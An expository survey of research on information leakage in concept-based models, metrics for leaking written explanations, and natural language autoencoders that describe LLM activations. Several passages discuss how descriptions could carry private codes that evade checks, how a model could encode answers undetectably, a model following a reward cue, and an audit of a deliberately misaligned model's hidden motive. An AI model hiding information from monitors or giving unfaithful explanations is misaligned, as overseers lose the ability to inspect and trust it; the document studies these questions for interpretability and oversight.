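Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure two kinds of leakage. A score leaks if it carries more information than the true concept does about the label, or about the other concepts. In one of their examples, the label is yes if either of two concepts is present. If the concepts are independent and each is present half the time, one true concept carries 0.31 bits about the label. A score that copied the label would carry 0.81 bits, so half a bit would have leaked.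 When they put little weight on the concepts in training, the scores for one concept came to resemble the label more than the concept. With more weight, a soft model was about as accurate on the concepts as a hard one but still leaked, so accuracy on concepts is a poor test for leakage.

Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to several causes, including too little weight on the concepts, an incomplete list of concepts, label predictors that are too simple, and representations that can hold too much information. For example, a label predictor that only adds up weighted scores cannot work out whether *exactly one* of two concepts is present, so joint training can push the concept predictor to encode the answer in the scores. *Concept embedding models*, which represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score, leaked heavily at every setting the researchers tried.

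They treat correcting concepts as a one-sided test for leakage. If the corrections make the predictions worse, the model has leaked, but a model whose predictions improve may have leaked too.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied Parisini and colleagues' measures to four kinds of model, training each once. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for leakage about the label, and an energy-based model scored 0.002. But the energy-based model predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores don't have to carry extra information about the label.

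Some researchers try to reduce leakage during training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains "minimal" models so that each concept's representation is predictable from the concept alone, which leaves less room for other information. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) directly penalizes leaked information about the label. Its method also reduced leakage between concepts, but it reduced leakage about the label by only 30 percent.

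### Whether the concept list is to blame

Leakage can occur even when the concept list is complete. Havasi and colleagues' joint models leaked although the full concept lists contained everything the inputs could reveal about the label. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave their model all three concepts in the artificial data, each concept's score still contained some information about the other two, even though the concepts were unrelated. These leaks came from soft scores and the way the models were trained. But an incomplete list makes leakage more useful for prediction, because the scores can then supply information about the label that the concepts lack.

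Espinosa Zarlenga, who helped to develop concept embedding models, argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that most real lists of concepts are incomplete, so an accurate model has to get information from somewhere else. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it supplies what the concepts lack and leaves the information about each concept in the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage this, training also rewards the model for predicting the right label when all its concepts are replaced with the true ones.

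The main example is a bird model with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers beside them. It named 73.3 percent of species correctly, compared with 47.6 percent for an independent model with the same 22 concepts. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the first improved when people corrected its concept predictions. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models' label predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as for two independent models trained from different starting points.

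This is good evidence that the model uses its named concepts sensibly. But it doesn't show what the other 500 numbers contribute, and they probably account for most of the extra 26 percentage points. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage would explain no more and would misclassify half the birds. That is fair, but it is a better argument for putting the extra information in a separate, declared channel than for hiding it in scores named after wings and beaks.

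Even a separate channel can interfere with corrections. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proved that corrections can do serious harm even when leakage comes very close to meeting both conditions. The label predictor may have learned to use unnamed information to offset a typical mistake about a concept. If a person corrects the mistake, the offset remains and can push the prediction the wrong way.

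Verghese and colleagues tested this on bird photographs, using 80 different lists of 50 concepts, with concepts labeled separately for each photograph. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Espinosa Zarlenga's training method made the models better on average once every concept was correct. But in 91 percent of the orders, the average prediction was at some point worse than with no corrections. The harm was usually small, but a busy user who corrects only a few concepts would stop partway through.

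They then added a penalty for any single correction that makes a prediction worse. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51 percent and the average size of the worst harm by more than 90 percent, with almost no change in accuracy. Harm was more common when the list left out more of what distinguishes the species, so a more complete list would probably make corrections safer even in a model that is allowed to leak.

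## Written reasons that state the answer

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences instead of concept scores. Suppose someone asks a model where to keep mushrooms fresh, and it answers "in the refrigerator" and explains, "The refrigerator keeps mushrooms fresh." A reader can predict the answer perfectly from this explanation but learns nothing about why the model gave it. A better explanation would be that food spoils more slowly in the cold, which would also help the reader predict what the model will say about strawberries.

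A length limit would not exclude restatements of the answer, because they are shorter than most real reasons. Researchers have instead looked for scoring methods that give restatements little credit. They start from *simulatability*, how well a reader can predict a model's output when given an explanation of it. The reader is usually another language model, since the tests need thousands of predictions.

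### Scoring leaking explanations separately

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score that takes four steps to calculate:

1. Give the reader the explanation without the question. If the reader can still predict the model's output, the explanation is *leaking*.
2. Compare the reader's prediction from the question alone with its prediction from the question and explanation together. The explanation scores 1 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise.
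3. Average these scores over the leaking explanations, and separately over the others.
4. Take the average of the two results, so that both groups count equally.

In an invented example, a model explains 100 answers, and 80 of the explanations leak. Those 80 explanations raise the reader's correct predictions from 60 to 80, a gain of 25 percentage points. For the other 20, correct predictions fall from 10 to 9, a loss of 5 points. Overall, the reader goes from 70 correct to 89, a raw gain of 19 points. The adjusted score is the average of the two groups' changes, 25 and −5, which is 10.

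The adjustment keeps the leaking explanations from outweighing the others, but it doesn't distinguish restatements from reasons. If all 80 leaking explanations were bare restatements, the score would still be 10. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The explanation, "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", leaks the answer, "exhaustion", and still scores 1.

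Hase and colleagues tested the score on two collections of questions that come with explanations written by people. CoS-E contains multiple-choice questions about common sense. In e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They compared people's explanations with those of four kinds of model:

| Who explains, and how | Reader's accuracy, CoS-E | Adjusted score, CoS-E | Reader's accuracy, e-SNLI | Adjusted score, e-SNLI |
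|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 | 98.4% | 4.3 |
| Model writes a reason for every possible answer, then chooses | 88.5% | 10.3 | 99.8% | 6.7 |
| Model explains first, then answers | 82.2% | 3.8 | 93.9% | 0.6 |
| Model answers first, then explains that answer | 92.3% | −1.3 | 99.97% | 4.3 |
| Model answers and explains separately | 81.1% | −7.1 | 93.7% | −15.8 |

On the common-sense questions, the reader was most accurate with the model that answers first, but that model's adjusted score was about zero. The scores have margins of error of up to 4.5 points, partly because the smaller group can contain very few explanations.

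Three of the researchers then did the reader's task on 600 examples. Their judgments of which explanations leaked correlated with the automatic reader's at 0.53, but the scores for individual explanations correlated at only 0.29. The automatic reader also missed many leaks. The researchers could predict the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations it classed as not leaking.

Paid online workers also gave the explanations 902 quality ratings, which had little relation to the adjusted scores. The best predictor of a high rating was that the explanation alone gave away the answer. Perhaps people like to see the answer stated, or perhaps good explanations usually imply it.

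### Subtracting a restatement

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, tried to credit only what an explanation adds to a restatement. For each question, a program combines the question and answer into one sentence, like the one about mushrooms. The score is then

REV = surprise at the answer given the restatement − surprise given the restatement and the explanation

An explanation that only restates the answer should score about zero. People who judged 230 examples ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as the REV scores, but the leakage-adjusted scores gave a different order. REV scores were also very low for the human explanations in e-SNLI, many of which follow a template such as "A implies B".

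Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV does not check facts and can give a high score to a reason for a wrong answer. They applied it to two language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, on common-sense questions. GPT-3 was right 77 percent of the time and LaMDA 59 percent, but their explanations had similar average scores, 0.92 and 0.99. If we want to learn why a model gave a wrong answer, we need a reason for that answer, but REV doesn't test whether the model used the reason it gave.

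More seriously, the restatement already contains the answer. If the reader can work out the answer from it, even the best explanation can't make that answer less surprising. REV's reader also never sees the original question, so an "explanation" that only repeats the question gives it new information. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that repeating the question scored 0.436 on REV, far more than real reasons did on the same kind of question.

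Their own method, RORA, tries to make the reader ignore the leak:

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. The words it relies on most are probably leaks, because a small model is unlikely to follow the reasoning.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, but the correct answer stays the same.
3. The reader trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that differs between them.
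4. The score is the amount by which the explanation reduces this reader's surprise, compared with a reader who sees only the question.

Jiang and colleagues tried the three scores on yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. People had supplied relevant facts for each question, for example that Norris is a person and that people can ride horses.

| Explanation | Leakage-adjusted score | REV | RORA |
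|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts, plus "The answer is True" | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated as one sentence | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Only RORA ranks both sets of facts above both restatements. The leakage-adjusted score is undefined in two rows because every explanation in them leaks, which leaves the non-leaking group empty. RORA's scores for individual explanations also correlated better with human ratings (0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV).

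RORA depends on finding the leaks. When the researchers set the first step to flag fewer words, restatements earned credit that they lost under a stricter setting. When they made the penalty in the third step very large, all scores fell toward zero, including those of good reasons. A model could probably also earn credit by using a code that the small model cannot detect, such as listing the facts in one order when the answer is yes and in another when it is no. RORA doesn't check facts either, so a false but relevant reason can score well. Like REV, it measures how well a reason supports an answer, which a reason can do even if the model never used it. For instance, when Llama 3 listed the words that mattered, it often left out the sentence that had determined its choice.

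### Good reasons that imply the answer

Under all three scores, an explanation that gives away the answer is a problem, but good reasons often give it away. For example, if the reason is that Norris is a person and people can ride horses, it follows that Norris can ride a horse. Hempel and Oppenheim even required an explanation to entail its outcome. Hase and colleagues estimate that people's own explanations give away the answer about 85 percent of the time in CoS-E and 97 percent in e-SNLI, and they say this does not make an explanation bad. A method that removes everything that gives away the answer would remove many good reasons.

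We can separate reasons from restatements better by asking a different question, just as the forty-first coin toss separated the rule from the lookup table. If the reader has to predict the model's answer about Serena Williams and a horse, knowing that people can ride horses still helps, but "The answer is True" does not. We can also replace Norris with a goldfish in the original question. If the model answered yes because Norris is a person, its answer should change.

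This test doesn't penalize an explanation for implying the original answer, so nobody has to decide which words give that answer away. The test needs a comparison with a reader who has no explanation, because most readers could guess the answer about the goldfish without one.

### New questions without new explanations

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of this kind, made up of yes-or-no questions on twelve topics, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. Most of the questions have no agreed answer, so a reader cannot do well just by knowing the facts. Each question comes from a template with five blanks, and the test questions include phrases that never appear in the examples.

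The reader, GPT-4, sees ten similar questions, the model's probability of answering yes to each, and an explanation of each answer. It then predicts the model's probability of answering yes to a new question. It never sees an explanation of the answer it has to predict, so no explanation can state that answer.

Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation on two small language models: the model's own written reasons, a similar question that the model had answered differently, and two lists of influential words. They scored the reader's predictions by the extra surprise from using the reader's probabilities instead of the model's real ones, so lower is better. Without explanations, the average was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and from 0.08 to 0.10 for the second. The second model's own reasons made the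 predictions slightly worse.

The reader could use good explanations. For an artificial model that followed a simple formula, a vague description of the formula reduced the error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. Ten people who took the reader's place on part of the test also got no clear overall benefit from any kind of explanation, although written reasons helped them with hiring decisions. Both models were weak even by the standards of 2023, so their explanations may have been unusually poor.

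Mills and colleagues point out that an explanation could in principle copy all of a model's parameters, which would allow perfect predictions with little understanding. A size limit would exclude such an explanation. It would also be less likely to favor restatements than a limit on explanations of single answers would, because restating an answer doesn't help with new questions.

### What newer models' explanations add

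Later studies of stronger models found that explanations do help predict a model's answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on yes-or-no judgments about people and cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model explained its answer, and five other models then predicted its answer to a similar case, which usually differed in one or two details. There were 7,000 of these pairs of cases.

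Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that explanations deliver:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, for example, they add 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30 percent of the possible gain. The 18 models' explanations produced between 11 and 37 percent of the possible gain, which amounts to 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The average was 43 percent for questions about diabetes and 6 percent for moral dilemmas.

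Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five readers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men when it could have swerved and killed four women. Its stated principle was to avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle fits the first answer, but anyone who relied on it would have wrongly predicted that the model would let the car drive on again.

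Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the improvement fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent, and for the other four families it fell by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points. They take these drops as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But about nine-tenths of the improvement remained when another model wrote the explanation, so most of it seems to come from the explanations describing a sensible way to judge such cases.

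Step-by-step reasoning gives a similar result. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave three models questions about short passages, then had GPT-5-mini predict the models' answers to other questions about the same passages. Reasoning that a model wrote before answering raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, while a justification written afterwards added only 3 to 4. Naming the most influential sentence in the passage added 10 to 17 points, but naming the most influential word made almost no difference.

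Llama 3's reasoning added 24 points when the reader had to predict Llama 3's answers, and 18 on average when the reader had to predict the other two models' answers. Much of what the reader learned was therefore about the passage, not about Llama 3. A new question is also a good test only if the explanation does not already answer it, and two questions about one passage may depend on the same fact. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The new question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, so the reasoning nearly gave away that the model would decline to answer.

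People seem to benefit less from explanations than language models do. In an earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Two language models that did the same task improved by about 15 and 30 percentage points. The models could decline to guess, so some of their gain may come from guessing more often. The study was small, but it suggests that an explanation can make people feel they understand a model much better than they do.

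In most of these studies, the researchers chose in advance what to change in the question. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for odd behavior in models' responses to real users' prompts and searched for its cause by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called two of its inputs "max" and "min", although its results could be larger than "max". When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

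The researchers turned such experiments into a test in which a reader sees the original conversation and predicts whether a particular edit would change the behavior. Three tools that read a model's internal activations, including natural language autoencoders, did not help the reader.

They also trained two models on the results. Both became much better at predicting which edits would change their own behavior, about as good as a strong outside model that read the same conversation. In a separate test with two small models trained on the same data, each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. This doesn't support the idea that models have special knowledge of themselves, although Mayne and colleagues tested written explanations and larger models.

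Training the models to write explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weak readers predict the effects of edits, but their confident, specific claims were often wrong and misled strong readers. Karvonen and colleagues also warn against relying on tests that plant a hint in the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and check whether the model reports the hint's influence. They cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions.

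## Text descriptions from which a model's internal state is rebuilt

A language model can write a false reason for its answer without making the answer worse, because the answer doesn't have to depend on the reason. Several researchers have tried to create that dependence by making a model predict from text that people can read. If the text leaves out information the prediction needs, the prediction gets worse, so training should favor text that includes it.

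Paul Christiano proposed a system of this kind around 2020, under which people judge the text. The usual illustration of the idea, *imitative generalization*, involves photographs of dogs. Suppose every husky in the labeled photographs stands on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs stand on grass. A neural network may learn that a picture with a white lower half shows a husky. A person would find that rule absurd and prefer "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks a bit like a wolf", although both rules fit the labeled photographs equally well. Imitative generalization uses the person's preference:

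1. A computer searches for a text, z, that explains how to recognize each breed.
2. It gives each z the score log P(z) + the sum of log P(label given photograph and z). P(z) is how plausible people find the text, and the other probabilities are the ones people give to the known labels when they use it.
3. People label some of the new photographs with the help of the best z, and a network learns to imitate them.

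This is a negated two-part description length, with people's opinion of a hypothesis in place of its length. It avoids the need to choose a language for measuring hypotheses, but it requires someone to judge z. A guide to dog breeds might be a few pages long, while a text containing everything a large model has learned would be more like a library, or like the model's own parameters with notes on what each part does. A person can label one photograph using only the passage about similar dogs, but they must consider all of z to judge whether it is plausible, because claims in different places can support or contradict one another.

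Supporters suggest that people could compare two versions of z at a time, with help from other AI systems. It is unclear whether these comparisons would produce a sound judgment of the whole. If someone annotating a network calls its snow detector a "husky detector", the annotated network still fits every labeled photograph. Only a judge who notices that ears and fur have no effect on the detector will reject that description.

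A proposal that won a prize in a 2022 ARC contest relies less on judges. It splits a program that predicts videos into a reporter and a predictor. The reporter sees the first half of a video and answers the predictor's questions in ordinary language, and the predictor must work out the second half from those answers. If the reporter described only what a human viewer would believe, it would leave out information that the predictor needs. But the predictor could ask what the input was, or the reporter could encode information in its phrasing. The proposal suggests penalizing long or unpredictable answers, but acknowledges that this would stop only simple codes.

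### Rules for a world of squares and pyramids

In *Explanatory Learning*, Norelli, Mariani and colleagues (2022) built a working system for a much simpler world. In their game, Odeen, each row has six positions, and each position is empty or holds a red or blue square or pyramid. Pyramids can point up or down, so there are 117,649 possible rows. A secret rule, such as "at least one square at the right of a red pyramid", determines which rows are correct.

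One network takes 32 rows marked correct or incorrect and proposes up to 300 rules. A second network, the interpreter, takes a rule and a row and predicts whether the row fits the rule. The system keeps the rule that works best on the 32 known rows, then uses it to classify 1,176 new ones. It identified the right rule in 880 of 1,132 new games (77.7 percent), as judged by these classifications.

An ordinary network learned both to classify rows and to write out a rule. By the same measure, it identified the right rule in 22.5 percent of games, but the rule it wrote was right only 3.5 percent of the time. Its classifications did not depend on its written rule, so it could classify well even when that rule was wrong.

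Odeen has two safeguards against leakage. The networks were trained separately, on 1,438 true rules, so they could not develop a private code. There are also only about 25,000 valid rules, so naming one takes less than 15 bits, which is too few to list the answers for even the 32 known rows.

The interpreter can handle some ungrammatical rules. It correctly interpreted "at least one pointing up" as a rule about pyramids, which a hand-written interpreter could not do. With plenty of training data, this flexibility made the system slightly more accurate, but an interpreter that can understand ungrammatical text may also extract information that isn't in the text's literal meaning.

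### From numbers to words and back

Norelli and colleagues could train their interpreter on true rules because they had invented the world. Nobody has a collection of true descriptions of what happens inside a language model. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced a method in May 2026 that does without one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, judge a description by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it. A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, works like this:

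1. The model under study reads some text. Researchers record its activation at one token and one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. A modified copy of the model, the *verbalizer*, receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and describes it in four or five short passages.
3. Another modified copy, the *reconstructor*, sees only the description and produces a new list of numbers.
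4. Training compares the two lists. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared error, and makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that led to small errors.

The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. A score of 1 means the activations are rebuilt perfectly, and 0 means the rebuilt activations are no more accurate than guessing the mean.

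An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. They first trained both halves of the NLA on these guesses, which typically brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training to reduce the rebuilding error raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. During this second stage, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had learned in the first.

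Some of the descriptions passed independent tests. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activation. About half the time, Claude's next line rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead.

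In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer. They later found such examples, so the descriptions had helped them predict something that was not in the conversation.

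Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test in which an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing that model's training data. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3 percent of the time without one.

### What the length limit prevents

The text that a model has processed determines its activation. A verbalizer that copied the whole text would give the reconstructor enough information to rebuild the activation, but would not show a person how the model had interpreted the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept the descriptions under 500 tokens and trained on activations from longer texts, so a description cannot contain a complete copy. It can still contain part of the text, and the descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences.

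The limit also leaves room for a private code. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token sequence can carry about 8,300 bits if nobody else has to understand it. In early runs without the practice stage, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their FVE kept rising.

The researchers looked for hidden codes in the finished NLAs by rewriting the descriptions and measuring how much worse the rebuilding became. Reordering the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French caused only small drops in FVE, and the drops did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more. But those changes also remove content, so the larger drops are not clear evidence of a code.

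These tests can find a code in the wording or order of a description, but not one made of false statements. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "a history of Portugal" whenever the text was about Peru, and the reconstructor had learned what this meant. Translating the description into French wouldn't reveal the code, because the reconstruction would be just as good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves more generally that if the verbalizer consistently swaps the meanings of its descriptions and the reconstructor undoes the swap, every reconstruction score stays the same. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a description is true when taken at face value.

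As with the selected pixels, one way to check for a private code is to use a reader that wasn't trained on it. Denamganaï tried this with NLAs that Anthropic had released for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A reconstructor from a different family of NLAs did no worse on the Qwen descriptions than their own reconstructor. For Gemma, the original reconstructor did better on some tests, which suggests that it and its verbalizer had developed private conventions.

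### Useful descriptions full of false claims

Many claims in the descriptions are false even when there is no sign of a private code. One description of the couplet about the carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about specific details. For Opus 4.6, the rates were about 64 percent and 24 percent. They also found that false claims usually had some connection with the text. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training.

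They also deleted claims one at a time and rebuilt the activation from what was left. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy to identify individual false claims. Repetition was a better guide, because a claim that appeared in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens was more likely to be true.

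Further training did not gradually remove the false claims, though it should have if true claims help more. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the content of the text, not to whether it is true. On their reading, true claims score better because they tend to be closest, and a false claim about a related subject still gets part of the reward.

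Two researchers tested how far this could go by changing the guesses that an NLA trains on. They used Qwen2.5-7B, and Claude wrote the guesses. In one run, they ended every guess with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but it disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of training on the rebuilding error. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the guesses, mentions of the city fell to 9 percent of descriptions after 100 rounds and 0.6 percent after 200. The 150-token limit on descriptions helped remove this text, because a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping to tell activations apart.

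In another run, they told Claude to make every statement in its guesses false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the verbalizer's claims about 1,000 new texts, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the text:

| Practice guesses | FVE after practice | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after practice | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

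Fewer than one in a hundred claims from the NLA that started from falsehoods were plausible, yet it almost caught up with the ordinary NLA in rebuilding activations. Training made its claims slightly more plausible, but made the ordinary NLA's claims much less plausible.

One explanation is that a few true details account for most of the score, and the rest of the description has little effect whether it is true or false. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. When the researchers kept only the final paragraph of each sincere guess, which deals with the last token, the NLA still reached an FVE of 0.67.

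The other explanation is that the falsehoods were informative. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a kind of Latin American textile art. Claude guessed, wrongly, that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. A reconstructor can still infer from this that the text is about a traditional craft. If Claude makes similar false guesses about similar texts, the reconstructor can learn to use them, as in the invented example of Portugal and Peru. The experiment does not show how much each explanation contributes.

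The exact percentages may not apply to larger models. Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, and the researchers used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had for the same model. Even their ordinary NLA made far fewer plausible claims than the one for Opus 4.6, although it rebuilt activations more accurately (an FVE of 0.70 against 0.61). A higher FVE therefore does not necessarily mean more truthful descriptions.

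Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) later found much the same pattern in other models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, they repeated Anthropic's training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. As rebuilding improved, a combined measure of unsupported claims and bad writing rose, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96.

They also examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in the descriptions. But a separate language model, given only the description, picked the text's true continuation from ten options 96.6 to 99.0 percent of the time. That model had not been trained with the verbalizer, so a private code is unlikely to explain its accuracy.

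"Unsupported" is a strict standard, since a verbalizer could correctly guess what comes next and still fail it. But many of the errors are obvious. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description listed Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reader can still tell that the text is about somebody's real name, and perhaps that the name has a double l. That would be enough to choose the right continuation from ten.

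### Which text, and what is true of it

Choosing among ten continuations is easy if the wrong ones are about other subjects. Denamganaï made the choice harder by writing a true account of each conversation, then making false versions by changing one or two details, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Language models and other programs tried to pick out the true account using an NLA description. The score was their improvement over using descriptions shuffled among conversations, as a share of the largest improvement possible.

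When the alternatives came from other conversations, the Qwen descriptions gave 58 to 74 percent of the possible improvement. When the alternatives differed only in details, a language model that read the descriptions achieved 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma, compared with 92 to 100 percent when it read the conversation itself. The private conventions in Gemma's NLA did not explain the failure, because Qwen's NLA did at least as badly without them.

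Lek and colleagues found somewhat stronger evidence that the descriptions preserve details. They used pairs of texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked a language model who had lent the book. On average, the model gave the correct answer roughly 3 to 11 times as much probability with the right description as with the other text's description. Before training on the rebuilding error, it gave only about 2 to 3 times as much. The two tests are hard to compare. Together, they suggest that the descriptions contain some details, but that a reader cannot rely on any particular one.

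A description is easy to check against the text, but people want NLAs mainly to learn what a model is doing with the text. Šekrst and Geld illustrate the difficulty with an invented description in which the activation responds to apologetic words such as "unfortunately" and marks the model's decision to break bad news gently. The part about the words may be enough to identify the activation. If so, someone could delete the part about bad news, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without affecting how well the activation is rebuilt. The score would then be evidence that the description identifies the activation, but not that it is right about what the model is doing.

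Anthropic's experiments with edited descriptions partly answer this. In one, researchers asked Claude for an odd number, but its instructions said even numbers would be rewarded. Claude usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and altered the activation to match, Claude gave odd numbers more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so Claude was not just repeating a word from it. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice, but argue that it might represent the task's instructions rather than a belief about rewards.

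They propose running this kind of test routinely. A researcher would edit a claim about what the model is doing and see whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it does not, the researcher would mark the claim as unverified. If it does, the researcher would use the change to alter the model's activation and check whether the model then behaves as the claim predicts. The claim would then have to predict something other than the activation it came from, which the rebuilding score never requires.

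Denamganaï tested whether the descriptions reveal if a hint in the question caused the model's answer, which the conversation does not show. Running the model again without the hint established whether it had. A simple formula fitted to the activations could often be used to determine whether the hint had mattered, so the activations contained this information, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. This may help explain why NLAs did not improve predictions in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments with edited prompts.

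Still, NLAs can reveal some things that a model does not report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. With nearly every phrasing of the questions, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The verbalizer had apparently expressed information that the model used but could not state. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either source, so this advantage may be smaller for stronger models.

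### Changing what training rewards

One reason for the false claims may be that some true claims don't reduce the rebuilding error. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely activations, which we can picture as arrows of length one pointing up, down, left and right. Suppose a description correctly rules out up and down. The reconstructor has to make a single guess, for example right. The squared error is 0 if the arrow points right and 4 if it points left, for an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess would also have an error of 2 for each of the vertical arrows, so the average would still be 2, even though the description halves the number of possibilities.

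Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the description and a blurred copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the blur. If the blurred arrow lies between right and up, a description that rules out up is now useful. On the three models they retrained, this reduced the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted from 78–84 percent to 61–73 percent, while the descriptions remained about as useful for prediction. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, which is not surprising, because Flow-NLA also rewards a false claim if it helps recover the activation.

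For the last 50 rounds of training, Bazzani and Mossing had a language model check the verbalizer's claims against the text, reward the true ones, and penalize the false ones. The claims became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. A vague claim is less likely to be penalized because fewer facts could contradict it, but the reader also learns less from it. Checking claims against the text also doesn't show whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true.

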